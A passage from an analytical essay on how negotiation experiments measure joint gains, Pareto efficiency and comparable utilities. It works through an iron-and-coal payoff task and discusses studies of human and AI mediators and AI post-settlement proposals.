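| Total | 100 | 100 | 118.4 |

If all four issues are opposed, a buyer and an average seller can together reach 118.4 points, 18.4 more than the compromise. They do this mainly by trading a refund from the seller for the removal of the buyer's review. The cosine index for this pair is only 0.08, but many disputes had a larger potential because individual sellers differed widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points on the refund alone.

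However, the apology is not really an opposed issue. Participants said how much they wanted to receive one, and both sides can apologise. If they do, each side gets the full weight it placed on the apology, and the highest total rises to 131.4. Similar weights on the apology lower the joint gain expected from the cosine index, even though both sides could receive one.

Sellers also changed their answers, which adds further error. The rank correlation between their answers before and after the dispute averaged about 0.58, roughly what results with four issues if someone swaps her top two priorities and also her bottom two. If the average seller did this, the potential on opposed issues would rise from 18 points to 28. An index calculated from the first set of answers may therefore be quite inaccurate for many participants.

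Hale and Gratch scored the deal for each party by multiplying the party's stated weights by the levels it achieved, from 0 to 1, and adding the results. If either side walked away, the dispute counted as zero.

| Condition | Disputes | Impasses | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). Hale and Gratch then left out the disputes without a mediator and tested whether the benefit of an AI mediator over a human one depended on the cosine index. Joint points rose more steeply with the index when the mediator was an AI, but the interaction narrowly missed significance (β = 0.37, p = 0.056). The interaction was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Hale and Gratch conclude that AI mediators outperform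 human ones at realising joint potential.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports, even ignoring the p-value. Of the 105 disputes in the comparison, 55 ended in impasse and so scored zero. An agreement with the average seller is worth between 69 points, if it settles every issue in the least valuable way, and 131. Whether the parties agreed at all therefore affects the joint score more than how well they traded. Suppose every agreement in the high-potential disputes is worth 120 points. If AI mediators bring seven out of ten of these disputes to agreement and human mediators bring four, the averages are 84 and 48. If the agreement rates are equal where potential is low, the analysis will show an interaction even though no pair found a better trade than any other.

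The way potential varied makes this more likely. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund, so a seller has a high index mainly when she cares little about the refund and a lot about something else. Such a seller can easily grant what the buyer most wants, so the index may partly measure how easy a dispute is to settle. The researchers could not randomly assign sellers a high or low index.

Some evidence suggests that the AI mediators helped people trade. They suggested a trade-off at 38% of their opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages also fell significantly after an AI mediator's message, but not after a human mediator's. Such suggestions would be a real benefit if they turned would-be impasses into agreements. But to show that mediation produced better trades, Hale and Gratch would need to compare realised shares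 among the 50 mediated disputes that ended in agreement, and report separately how the impasse rate varied with potential. They published neither analysis. Fifty agreements would probably be too few to detect anything but a large difference.

### Comparing totals across studies

Anyone who combines experiments faces the problem of different ranges. In *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined joint gains in 38,063 negotiations, from what Parmar and Silpasuwanchai describe as over 300 papers, to find out whether negotiating more issues helps or hurts. Adding issues made no significant difference to joint gains up to three issues, but joint gains declined beyond that. The number of issues had no detectable effect on impasse rates, which the researchers analysed separately.

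An earlier version of the analysis, in Warsitzka's dissertation, covered 217 studies. Warsitzka argues that raw joint profits are not directly comparable across tasks because the range of achievable profits differs too much, so he divided each study's average joint profit by the highest the task allowed. He left out impasses because scoring them as zero or some invented value would have distorted a measure of the quality of agreements. On average, pairs reached about 85% of the maximum. The decline in this version started at five issues, and each further issue was associated with a drop of 2.33 percentage points.

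Dividing by the maximum removes the most obvious difference between tasks, but pairs that compromise halfway on every issue still score higher in a task with little potential for joint gains than in one with a lot. If payoffs rise in equal steps from zero, this compromise earns 1 / (2 − C) of the maximum, where C is the conflict strength coefficient. Majer and colleagues mention a 2012 experiment by Dimotakis and colleagues that used a coefficient of 0.94 in its competitive condition and 0.42 in its cooperative one. If its payoffs followed that pattern, pairs that compromised would score 94% and 63% respectively, and competition would wrongly appear to have made them better at finding joint gains.

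An average of 85% is therefore hard to interpret. It would mean a realised share of about 36% in the iron and coal task and roughly 60% in a task with a coefficient of 0.42. With a coefficient of 0.94, it would mean that pairs did worse than if they had split every difference. In Warsitzka's data, differences between articles accounted for 75% of the variation in the percentages. Some of that must reflect different participants and procedures, but some may reflect which task each laboratory used. The percentages also make effects look small. In the iron and coal task, a drop of 2.33 points is about 121 dollars, a tenth of the possible gain from trading.

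This matters for the finding about the number of issues, because if tasks with more issues also tend to offer more potential relative to the compromise deal, the percentage of the maximum will fall as issues are added even if people bargain equally well. Warsitzka's own experiments avoid this problem. In one comparison, he gave pairs either five or nine issues but kept the compromise total at 94,000 points and the highest total at 126,000, so even the raw totals are comparable. Pairs with nine issues earned less together than pairs with five, which supports the view that a long list of issues makes good trades harder to find.

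Parmar and Silpasuwanchai had participants negotiate one, three, five or seven issues without holding the range constant. Participants did this with and without a display that estimated what the AI landlord would accept. The researchers expressed each participant's own payoff as a percentage of the maximum for that session. Without the display, this percentage fell sharply beyond three issues. But they defined the joint payoff as the plain sum of both sides' points. That sum can help compare sessions with and without the display if the issues offered similar totals. It cannot show whether people did better with one issue or with seven, because seven issues offer far more points.

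Authors can save readers most of this trouble by reporting the compromise total and the highest possible total next to the average. Readers can then calculate the realised share, even when a study uses a different score.

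## Checking whether another deal would have been better for both

A deal can have a realised share below 100% even when there was no other deal that both parties would have preferred. The strong buyer's deal, (A, E, A), has a realised share of 50%, but no other deal dominates it. At (E, E, E), both parties could have done better. A researcher has to compare each party's payoffs separately to tell these cases apart.

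### What the highest total guarantees

A deal with the highest total is always Pareto optimal, and the proof is short. If a deal y dominates a deal x, then

U_buyer(y) ≥ U_buyer(x)

U_seller(y) ≥ U_seller(x)

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Adding them gives J(y) > J(x), which is impossible if x has the highest total.

The proof works for any number of issues, for payoffs that move in unequal steps, and for weighted sums in which both weights are positive. If the buyer's dollars count three times as much as the seller's, (A, A, A) has the highest weighted total, 12,000, compared with 10,400 for (A, I, E), so (A, A, A) is also Pareto optimal. Maximising the plain total therefore finds only some of the Pareto optimal deals.

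In the iron and coal task, three swaps are enough to find all of them:

- Moving iron one level towards A and coal one level towards I brings each party 150.
- Moving iron one level towards A and sulfur one level towards I brings the buyer 100 and the seller 50.
- Moving coal one level towards I and sulfur one level towards A brings the buyer 50 and the seller 100.

A deal is not Pareto optimal if any of these swaps is still possible. None is possible in the 25 deals that have iron and sulfur at A, iron at A and coal at I, or coal and sulfur at I. Each of these deals has the highest weighted total for some pair of positive weights, so all 25 are Pareto optimal. Nine of them share the highest unweighted total, 5,200, and the other 16 have unweighted totals from 4,000 to 5,050.

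The total does not rank other deals by efficiency. (B, I, D) has a total of 5,050, but both parties would do better with (A, I, E). No deal dominates (A, A, A), even though its total is only 4,000.

Pareto optimality also does not rank deals from good to bad. A deal that both parties could improve on may still be much better for one of them than a Pareto-optimal one. For example, the seller would lose 2,000 by moving from (E, E, E) to (A, A, A), so (A, A, A) is not better by the Pareto criterion, which CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* uses to compare allocations.

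### Counting the deals that dominate

The most direct test compares a signed deal with each of the other 728. As before, i and c are the numbers of levels that iron and coal lie below A in the table, and s is the same for sulfur. The payoffs are then

U_buyer = 4,000 − 50 × (5i + 2c + 3s)

U_seller = 50 × (2i + 5c + 3s)

Both brackets equal 40 at (E, E, E). A different deal dominates (E, E, E) if the buyer's bracket is 40 or less and the seller's is 40 or more. For sulfur levels A to I, the numbers of deals that meet both conditions are 9, 11, 12, 13, 12, 13, 12, 11 and 9, for a total of 102.

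For (B, H, E), the buyer's bracket is 31 and the seller's is 49. Only five deals dominate it:

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B, H, E), as signed | 2,450 | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| (A, I, D) | 2,750 | 2,450 | 5,200 |
| (B, I, D) | 2,500 | 2,550 | 5,050 |
| (A, I, E) | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| (A, H, F) | 2,550 | 2,500 | 5,050 |
| (A, I, F) | 2,450 | 2,750 | 5,200 |

The count for (A, A, A), which has the same total as (E, E, E), is zero.

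An experimenter can report the counts or the percentage of pairs that reached a Pareto optimal deal. The percentage is easy to understand but strict, since it treats a pair that signed (B, I, D) as no better than one that signed (E, E, E). It also depends on how common Pareto optimal deals are in the task. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report*, cite an experiment in which only 10% of 90 pairs reached one. A rate that low isn't necessarily poor, since pairs choosing deals at random in the iron and coal task would reach one only 3.4% of the time. Metcalfe (2000), in *Rethinking Pareto-efficiency and joint feasibility*, found that about half the outcomes in two negotiations among several parties were Pareto optimal. With more parties, any change is more likely to hurt one of them, so reaching a Pareto optimal deal may show little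 skill.

### Tripp and Sondak's index

Tripp and Sondak's evaluation of outcome measures focuses on impasse rates and Pareto efficiency. The counts above are a reason to measure efficiency as well as joint profit. Joint profit may be low because the parties missed a trade they would both have welcomed, or because one of them bargained hard and got nearly everything. Training people to find trades could help with the first problem but not the second.

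Henke (2023), in a thesis on business negotiation, gives a formula for scoring efficiency and traces it to Tripp and Sondak by way of a 1996 paper by Weingart and others:

index = 100 × (N_w − N_s) / ((N_b − N_s) + (N_w − N_s))

N_b is the number of deals that are better than the signed deal for at least one party and not worse for the other. N_w is the number that are worse for at least one party. N_s is the number that give both parties the same payoffs as the signed deal. Subtracting N_s makes sense only if the other two counts include these ties. For each of the three signed deals below, no other deal gives the same payoffs, so N_s is zero if the signed deal itself is left out, and subtracting it makes no difference.

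The definition of N_w matters much more, because it can be read in two ways that give quite different scores. Read literally, it includes deals that are worse for one party but much better for the other. It may instead be meant as the mirror image of N_b, which would include only deals that the signed deal dominates.

| Signed deal | Deals that dominate it | Deals it dominates | Index, literal reading | Index, dominated deals only |
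|---|---|---|---|---|
| (E, E, E) | 102 | 102 | 86.0% | 50% |
| (B, H, E) | 5 | 301 | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| (A, A, A) | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |

Read literally, the index is the percentage of other deals that do not dominate the signed one. A Pareto optimal deal always scores 100%, as it should on a measure of efficiency. But scores cluster near the top. A pair that made no trade scores 86%, even though each party could have earned 600 more.

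The narrower reading spreads the scores out but leaves (A, A, A) without a score. That deal neither dominates another deal nor is dominated by one, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Anyone who uses the index should therefore state which deals N_w includes and, ideally, report the counts.

Henke also applies the formula to each party's own points. N_b is then the number of deals that would have earned that party more, and N_w the number that would have earned it less. Henke calls the result the Pareto efficiency of the individual outcome, but it shows how the deal ranks among the possible deals on that party's points. For (A, A, A), the buyer scores 100% and the seller 0%.

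#### Efficiency when pairs fail to agree

These scores all exclude pairs that failed to agree. Like joint profit, they can therefore make a condition look better than it was if the pairs with the hardest conversations gave up. Tripp and Sondak wanted researchers to study impasses as an outcome in their own right.

Henke gives an impasse a value of 0% in the one-party version. For joint efficiency, it is better to treat walking away as one more possible outcome, if the reservation values are known. If the buyer and the seller could each earn 2,200 elsewhere, 45 deals dominate an impasse, so a pair that walks away has missed a better deal. If each could earn 2,700 elsewhere, no deal dominates an impasse, so walking away is Pareto optimal.

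### How far a deal is from the frontier

The number of dominating deals does not show how much the parties could have gained, and it depends on how finely the experimenter divides the issues. Suppose the experimenter allowed only levels A, E and I on each issue, leaving 27 possible deals instead of 729. The number that dominate (E, E, E) would fall from 102 to 5, but (A, I, E) would still be available and would still give each party 600 more than (E, E, E).

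The alternative is to measure the distance from the signed deal to the efficient frontier, the set of Pareto optimal deals. One way is to calculate how much more the buyer could earn without lowering the seller's payoff. At (E, E, E) the buyer could earn 1,200 more, because (A, I, A) gives the buyer 3,200 and leaves the seller at 2,000. At (B, H, E) the buyer could earn 300 more. Another way is to calculate how much the dominating deal with the highest total would add to the signed deal's total. That amount is zero if the signed deal is Pareto optimal and positive otherwise.

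| Signed deal | Buyer | Seller | Dominating deals | Most a dominating deal adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (B, H, E) | 2,450 | 2,450 | 5 | 300 |
| (B, A, A) | 3,750 | 100 | 4 | 450 |
| (E, E, E) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 102 | 1,200 |
| (A, A, A) | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures rank the first two deals differently. Fewer deals dominate (B, A, A), but one of them, (A, C, A), would give the buyer 50 more and the seller 400 more. Distance is the better measure of how much value the parties lost. It still requires choosing a direction, and Clyman's result that measures of joint performance favour particular divisions applies here too.

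Balakrishnan, Patton and Wilken (2016), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Efficiency of Negotiated Exchanges between Buyers and Sellers*, use data envelopment analysis, which estimates a frontier from the best results observed. This frontier can be misleading if nobody in the sample negotiated well. For example, if every pair had compromised on every issue, those compromises would look efficient.

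#### What each measure needs

Counting requires less information than measuring distance. To find the 102 deals, a researcher only needs to know how each party ranks the possible deals. Multiplying the buyer's payoffs by ten would not change the count. Measuring how much the buyer could gain without making the seller worse off also requires payoff amounts for the buyer. Measuring the gain in the total requires payoff amounts for both parties, on scales that can be added.

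To use either measure, analysts need to know what both parties want and which deals are possible. *Reducing Cognitive Effort in Scoring Negotiation Space Using the Fuzzy Clustering Model* adds that if the issues are numerical, analysts can draw a continuous frontier by assuming that packages between two efficient ones are possible and have scores in between. For iron, that would mean allowing prices between levels A and B.

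An analyst can sometimes show that a deal is inefficient without knowing both parties' exact preferences. In a stylised case by Kersten and Noronha, a union and an employer negotiate a salary and the number of widgets workers must produce before they receive a bonus. An analyst asks the union's team to compare packages and finds five that it values equally. He does not know the employer's preferences, but he can set upper and lower limits on how much salary the employer would trade for production. From this information he works out a region that must contain every efficient deal. The union's favoured offer, a salary of $5,200 and 1,800 widgets, lies outside that region, so he can call it inefficient, provided his limits are correct.

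Payoff tables may also make efficient deals easier to find in the lab than they are elsewhere. Henke describes an experiment in which Raiffa had participants negotiate ten issues as a city and a police union. Some participants received numerical scores, while others received verbal descriptions meant to convey the same priorities. A side with numbers did better than a side with words. When both sides had only words, joint gains varied widely across pairs and were far from the frontier.

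### Offering the parties a replacement

Outside the laboratory, there is usually no payoff table to check. Raiffa proposed a different procedure in 1985, the post-settlement settlement. The parties first reach an agreement in the ordinary way. A neutral third party then asks each of them separately what they care about and proposes a new agreement, which replaces the original only if both accept it.

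If both parties accept a new deal and know their own interests, it should be at least as good for each of them as the old one, and nobody has to assign points to find this out. A refusal shows at most that one party disliked this particular proposal, and some other deal might still have been better for both. Kersten and Noronha cite an experiment in which students who had reached an inefficient deal saw an efficient one and did not want to switch. People can have reasons for keeping a deal that are not counted in their payoffs.

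Yang and Nyarko (2026) explain in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* why the parties might be more open at this stage. A buyer who urgently needs a web domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline, and a seller who also wants a quick sale can say so.

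A procurement experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020) offers some support for this. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer valued most. When it was also the cheapest location for the suppliers, revealing it before the auction could lower the price through competition. Only 42% of bidders recommended this location before the auction, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

Yang and Nyarko also give the opposing view, that a post-settlement settlement is simply another negotiation with better fallbacks. The payoff table suggests this worry is partly justified. Suppose a pair has signed (E, E, E) and a third party looks for a replacement. (A, I, A) would give all of the extra 1,200 to the buyer, while (A, I, I) would give it all to the seller. The original deal protects what the parties have already won but doesn't settle how they will divide the new gain, so each still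 has a reason to exaggerate what it needs.

### Early results from negotiation software

Researchers first tried the procedure with software that computed better deals from preferences the parties had entered as numbers. Yang and Nyarko report two such studies. In one, by Rangaswamy and Shell (1997), 14 pairs reached the post-settlement feature with an inefficient deal. Six pairs reopened their deal, and three improved it. The other, by Gettinger and colleagues (2016), used a web-based negotiation system called Inspire and a scenario about bicycle parts. Of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal, 52 entered the post-settlement phase and 21, about 13% of the 163, improved their deal.

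The researchers already knew from the parties' stated preferences that better deals existed, so these low rates do not show that the original deals were hard to improve. One problem was that the parties had stated these preferences before negotiating. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said theirs had since shifted, which made the suggested packages unattractive, and Inspire did not let people revise theirs. The parties also had to negotiate with each other again, and some found that this revived the unpleasant side of bargaining. Only about half of the pairs that entered Inspire's post-settlement phase exchanged two or more messages.

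Finding trades across issues can also be too complex for most negotiators, according to Yang and Nyarko, who cite Hyder, Prietula and Weingart's *Getting to best* (2000). That paper's subtitle contrasts efficiency with optimality, and in the iron and coal task the two words could describe different sets of deals. Twenty-five deals are efficient in the sense that no other deal dominates them, and nine are optimal in the sense that they have the highest total. A pair that stops at the first deal both can accept may miss both sets.

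### An AI intermediary

Yang and Nyarko used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, as the third party. In January 2026 they recruited American adults online to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants chatted by text and could make binding offers with a price and optional other terms. Of 172 pairs, 161 reached an agreement.

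Each participant received $3 and could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good final agreement. Participants were told that they were not competing with their partners for the bonus and that price and other terms would both count. Those who reached no agreement received no bonus.

Control pairs kept whatever they had agreed. In the treatment condition, the model interviewed each party privately for three minutes. It could see the agreement and the chat but did not have the parties' confidential instructions unless they chose to share them. A second agent then used the original agreement and both interviews to write a replacement. Each party saw the two versions side by side and independently accepted or rejected the new one.

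Among the 75 treatment pairs with complete data, both parties accepted the proposal in 65 (87%), only one accepted in 9, and both refused in 1. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and lowered it in the other 2. The median price was $2,500 before and after.

What the model added was other terms, which people had rarely negotiated themselves. Only 8 of the 83 control agreements contained any, as did 12 of the 75 original agreements in the treatment condition, and many of these simply restated the price or who would own the domain. All 75 proposals contained some:

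| Type of term | Proposals that included it (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Closing date and payment | 70 |
| Transfer of the domain, and fees | 65 |
| Additional promises by a party | 44 |
| Assurances about the domain, and related assets | 33 |
| Written documentation | 21 |

Treatment participants knew from the start that an AI would look for improvements after they finished. Their original agreements contained other terms slightly more often than those in the control condition, so there is no sign that they signed unusually bare agreements and left the details to the AI, which would have made improvements easier to find.

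In the final survey, treatment participants rated their satisfaction with the agreement at 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in the control condition, a difference of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). Treatment participants also gave higher ratings for the fairness of the agreement (5.55 against 4.84), the negotiation process (5.84 against 5.20) and how satisfied they thought the other side was (5.99 against 5.64). They did not rate the agreement as significantly clearer or easier to carry out.

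### Does acceptance prove an improvement?

Yang and Nyarko take the acceptance rate to indicate that the model routinely found deals that dominated the originals. This is plausible, because both parties could keep their original deal without penalty, and the unchanged prices mean that the model was not simply moving money from one to the other. Some of the terms may also be real improvements. If a buyer needs the domain by Friday and the seller does not mind when the sale closes, writing Friday into the contract helps the buyer without hurting the seller. A payoff table that listed only prices would not have shown this improvement, because a deal is Pareto optimal only relative to the alternatives someone has thought of.

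But accepting a proposal is weaker evidence here than it would be in a real sale. Nobody owned a domain or would have to transfer one, so participants could promise to help with the transfer without having to do the work, which might take a real seller an evening. The bonus may also have encouraged acceptance. Participants knew that it depended on the whole agreement, including terms other than price, but the instructions did not give a formula. They could reasonably guess that a page of sensible-looking terms would earn more than a bare price.

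People may also have accepted because of who made the proposal. Yang and Nyarko cite research finding that terms seem more attractive when they come from a neutral party than from the other side. They expect this to offset people's tendency to stick with a deal they have signed. This effect may well help the parties reach a better deal, but it makes acceptance less useful as a test of whether the deal is better. The participants had also read that the AI would look for "win-win improvements".

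The pattern fits a general readiness to say yes. Of the 150 people in the 75 pairs, 139 accepted. If each had decided independently at that rate, both members would have accepted in about 64 pairs, almost exactly the number that did. With only 11 refusals, though, the same pattern could also have arisen because nearly all the proposals were good.

Participants were more selective in the interviews. Public recognition or promotion came up in 109 of 152 interviews, but only 29 of the 105 people who expressed a view clearly wanted it. By contrast, 16 of 18 wanted assurances about ownership. People were evidently willing to turn down ideas in conversation, so they are less likely to have accepted just anything. It would help to know how often the proposals included terms that one side had rejected in its interview.

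The satisfaction ratings cannot show whether the replacement agreements were better for both parties. As Yang and Nyarko acknowledge, control pairs had no comparable conversation after negotiating, so treatment participants may have been happier because they were asked about their interests or offered a deal described as good for both. Participants also took the survey only at the end, so their ratings of the replacement cannot be compared with earlier ratings of the original agreement. The ratings are also averages, which could rise even if some people accepted terms that made them worse off.

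A better control would give both groups the same interview, then offer each pair in one group its original deal written out at greater length, with nothing of substance added. If nearly 87% of those pairs also accepted, acceptance would be weak evidence that the new terms were better. Yang and Nyarko suggest an active control, tasks with objectively scored payoffs, and checks on whether the parties later carry out and value the new terms. If a pair at (E, E, E) in the iron and coal task accepted a replacement, a researcher could check whether it was one of the 102 deals that dominate (E, E, E).

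## When two parties' points can be added

A total weighs the buyer's gain against the seller's loss, and so assumes that a point is worth the same on either side.

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every entry in the seller's half of the iron and coal table by ten and changes nothing else. The seller still ranks all 729 deals in the same order and would make the same choices among them, including choices that involve risk, but the totals are quite different.

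| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total | Total with the seller's points × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, I, E), the full trade | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 | 28,600 |
| (E, E, E), the compromise | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| (A, A, A) | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| (I, I, I) | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

The deal (I, I, I) now has the highest total, though it gives the seller its best price on everything and leaves the buyer with nothing. For a pair that signs the full trade, the realised share falls from 100% to 37%, although neither party's preferences have changed.

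Smaller factors have less effect. If the seller's points are multiplied by any factor between 0.4 and 2.5, the highest total still comes from trading iron for coal, with the buyer getting its best price on iron and the seller its best price on coal. The iron price changes only above that range, and the coal price only below it. The sulfur price is much more sensitive. If the seller's points grow by just 1%, the highest total requires the seller's best price on sulfur too.

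### Why utility has no natural unit

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain why utilities can be rescaled. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory, a utility function records one person's choices. An analyst gives the person's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of an outcome between them is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

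The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If u describes someone's choices, so does

v = a × u + b

for any b and any positive a. With two parties, the constants b do no harm, because they add the same amount to every deal's total. The multipliers a decide how much each party counts, and nothing in either person's choices fixes them.

Two people with unmarked rulers of different lengths can work out how to convert between their units by measuring the same table. Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that for utility there seems to be no such "outside thing" for both people to measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) starts from this remark. Anyone who adds two parties' points needs either some other common reference or an argument for doing without one.

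### When the parties can pay each other

Money can supply the exchange rate between the parties' points. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2011) study software agents that trade indivisible items and may add side payments to any deal. They prove that payments can make a deal acceptable to everyone exactly when the deal raises the agents' total payoff.

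Let g_i be party i's gain from moving to the new deal, before any payment, and let p_i be what it pays, which is negative if it receives money. The payments sum to zero because the parties only pay each other. Party i accepts if g_i > p_i.

Suppose first that everyone accepts. Adding up the inequalities gives

Σ g_i > Σ p_i = 0

so the total has risen. Now suppose instead that the total rises by some amount G. With n parties, let each pay

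p_i = g_i − G / n

These payments sum to G − G = 0, and each party ends up ahead by G / n, so everyone accepts. This completes the proof.

No other deal dominates the strong buyer's deal, (A, E, A), but both parties can do better if one can pay the other. Moving to (A, I, A) would lower the buyer's payoff by 400 and raise the seller's by 1,000. If the seller also pays the buyer 700, each gains 300. With such payments, the parties can improve on any deal with a total below 5,200, so only nine of the 25 Pareto optimal deals are still efficient.

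The parties can use sulfur to compensate each other to a limited extent, since each step moves 150 points from one to the other. In (A, E, A) the buyer already has its best price on sulfur, so the seller has no further compensation to offer, and without money the parties are stuck there.

Payments would also let the parties settle one issue at a time. A step on iron costs the seller 100 and brings the buyer 250, so the buyer could pay 175 for it without discussing coal. Endriss and colleagues prove a similar result, that agents with additive utilities always reach the highest total if they trade single items for money whenever both sides gain.

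Trading one item at a time can fail when utilities are not additive. In one example, an owner has two items that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately. A buyer values either item at 3 and the pair at 8. The owner would lose at least 4 by giving up one item, but the buyer would pay at most 3 for it. The two can therefore trade only if the owner sells both items together, for example at a price of 7.5.

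The result on side payments is the best defence of using the total, but few laboratory tasks meet its conditions. It requires that participants can pay each other, which they usually cannot, and that their payoffs are amounts of money or something they would exchange for money at a constant rate. Even where payments are possible, Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that the parties may hide what a deal is worth to them and so miss one that would have helped both.

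A higher total also shows only that a payment could have compensated the loser. The total for (A, E, A) is 600 higher than for the compromise deal, but without a payment from the buyer, the seller is 1,000 worse off.

### When the points are money

If an experimenter pays both participants a cent for every ten points, the joint outcome measures how much money the pair took home. That total is meaningful regardless of how the participants feel about it. For example, a company whose two divisions negotiate might care only about their combined profit.

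Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, describes a single item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. If these figures are what each would pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, and doing so produces the larger total value. Economists call a total measured this way surplus.

Adding money is still different from adding well-being, because $50 may matter far more to one person than to another. Economists sometimes measure how well off people are by the income they would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as they are now. Caradonna and Raines note that there is little justification for comparing these amounts across people, and that the economist Paul Samuelson called sums of them a "perversion". They construct a case in which adding the amounts ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding utilities with a common unit.

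This objection matters less in an experiment with small stakes and randomly assigned roles. Richer participants are as likely to be buyers as sellers, so differences in how much a dollar matters to people should not systematically favour one role. Roles are not randomly assigned in a dispute between an employer and a dismissed worker, so these differences could systematically favour one side.

Points that nobody pays out lack even this common unit. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) score computer negotiators on randomly generated games and on games derived from position papers in a climate negotiation exercise. They add up each player's gain over a baseline in which nobody negotiates. Subtracting the baseline sets the zero point of each player's scale but not the size of its unit, so doubling one player's utilities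 would still double that player's influence on the score.

### Giving each party the same scale

Another approach is to rescale each party's payoffs so that failing to agree is worth 0 and that party's best possible deal is worth 1, and then add them. In the iron and coal task, the experimenter would divide both parties' payoffs by 4,000. If the seller's points had been multiplied by ten, the experimenter would divide them by 40,000 instead, which would remove the distortion. In the original table, both parties' payoffs run from 0 to 4,000, so adding them without rescaling ranks the deals in the same order.

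Normalising assumes that each party's best outcome should count equally, which is a judgement about fairness. For the item worth $100 to one person and $50 to the other, both values become 1, so the total is the same whoever gets the item. Asking people to divide 100 points among the issues, as in the jersey dispute, has the same effect. A seller who barely cares how the dispute ends has as many points as one who is desperate to win.

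The normalised sum can also depend on deals that nobody would choose. Suppose a new rule forbids any iron and coal deal that pays the seller more than 3,200. All nine deals with the highest total are still allowed, but the seller's best possible payoff falls to 3,200. The seller's points are now divided by this smaller number, so each one counts for more. Because of the cap, the normalised sum is now highest only at (A, I, I), which gives the seller its best price on sulfur and pays the buyer 2,000 and the seller 3,200.

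Other ways of normalising exist, and they can disagree. One is to equalise how much each party's payoffs vary across the possible outcomes. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between distant agents that cannot communicate, shows how this can go wrong. Two players each choose between two actions, which gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
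|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compromises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 compromises | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 compromises | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both compromise | −4 | 2 | −2 |

The two players' payoffs vary by the same amount, so normalising leaves the ranking unchanged. The deal with the highest sum gives player 1 a loss of 1, so a sensible player 1 would refuse it. If player 2 could transfer 2 to player 1, each would gain 1 and both would want that deal. Treutlein concludes that it is better to choose a compromise directly than to rely on a normalisation to determine it.

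### Adding or multiplying

John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the deal with the highest product of their gains over no agreement:

N(x) = (U_buyer(x) − r_buyer) × (U_seller(x) − r_seller)

The ranking of outcomes by product does not depend on either party's unit. Multiplying the seller's points, including its reservation value, by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the ranking stays the same. With reservation values of zero, (A, I, E) has the highest product in the iron and coal task on either scale.

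Maximizing the sum and maximizing the product can still lead to very different deals when both parties' scales run from 0 to 1. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, describes a family of such cases. In one, the parties can choose any point on the straight line between a deal that gives the first party 0 and the second 1, and a deal that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.02.

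| Rule | First party | Second party | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest product | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

The second party has to give up nearly everything to raise the sum by a hundredth. Steinerberger compares this with Robert Nozick's "utility monsters", imaginary beings that gain so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total utility would require sacrificing everyone to them. Here, though, the first party is only very slightly better than the second at turning concessions into utility.

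Steinerberger also measures how far apart the points from different rules can be on a square where each party's payoff runs from 0 to 1. Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain, lead to points at most 0.37 apart. The point with the largest sum can be 0.71 away from either of these.

Multiplying the parties' utilities can also favor wasteful outcomes. Suppose two people want one indivisible item. Giving it to either leaves the other with nothing, so the product is zero, while flipping a coin gives each a utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25. Peitler objects that an arbitrator who follows expected utility theory cannot strictly prefer the coin flip to both of the outcomes it might produce. He then imagines that flipping the coin risks destroying the item. Even if the item were destroyed nine times out of ten, each person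 would have a 5% chance of getting it, and the product would be 0.0025, which is still higher than if either person were simply given the item. Ranking the options by the sum of utilities would rule out this gamble.

Peitler argues that if people value having had a fair chance, this should already be part of their utilities. That is a reasonable answer in the coin-flip case, but it doesn't make the outcome with the highest total in Steinerberger's example any easier to accept.

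### What the axioms settle

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society's preferences must correspond to a weighted sum of its members' utilities if those preferences follow expected utility theory and respect the members' unanimous preferences. As *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, he did not identify the weights, so his theorem gives no reason to prefer the original iron and coal total to the one with the seller's points multiplied by ten.

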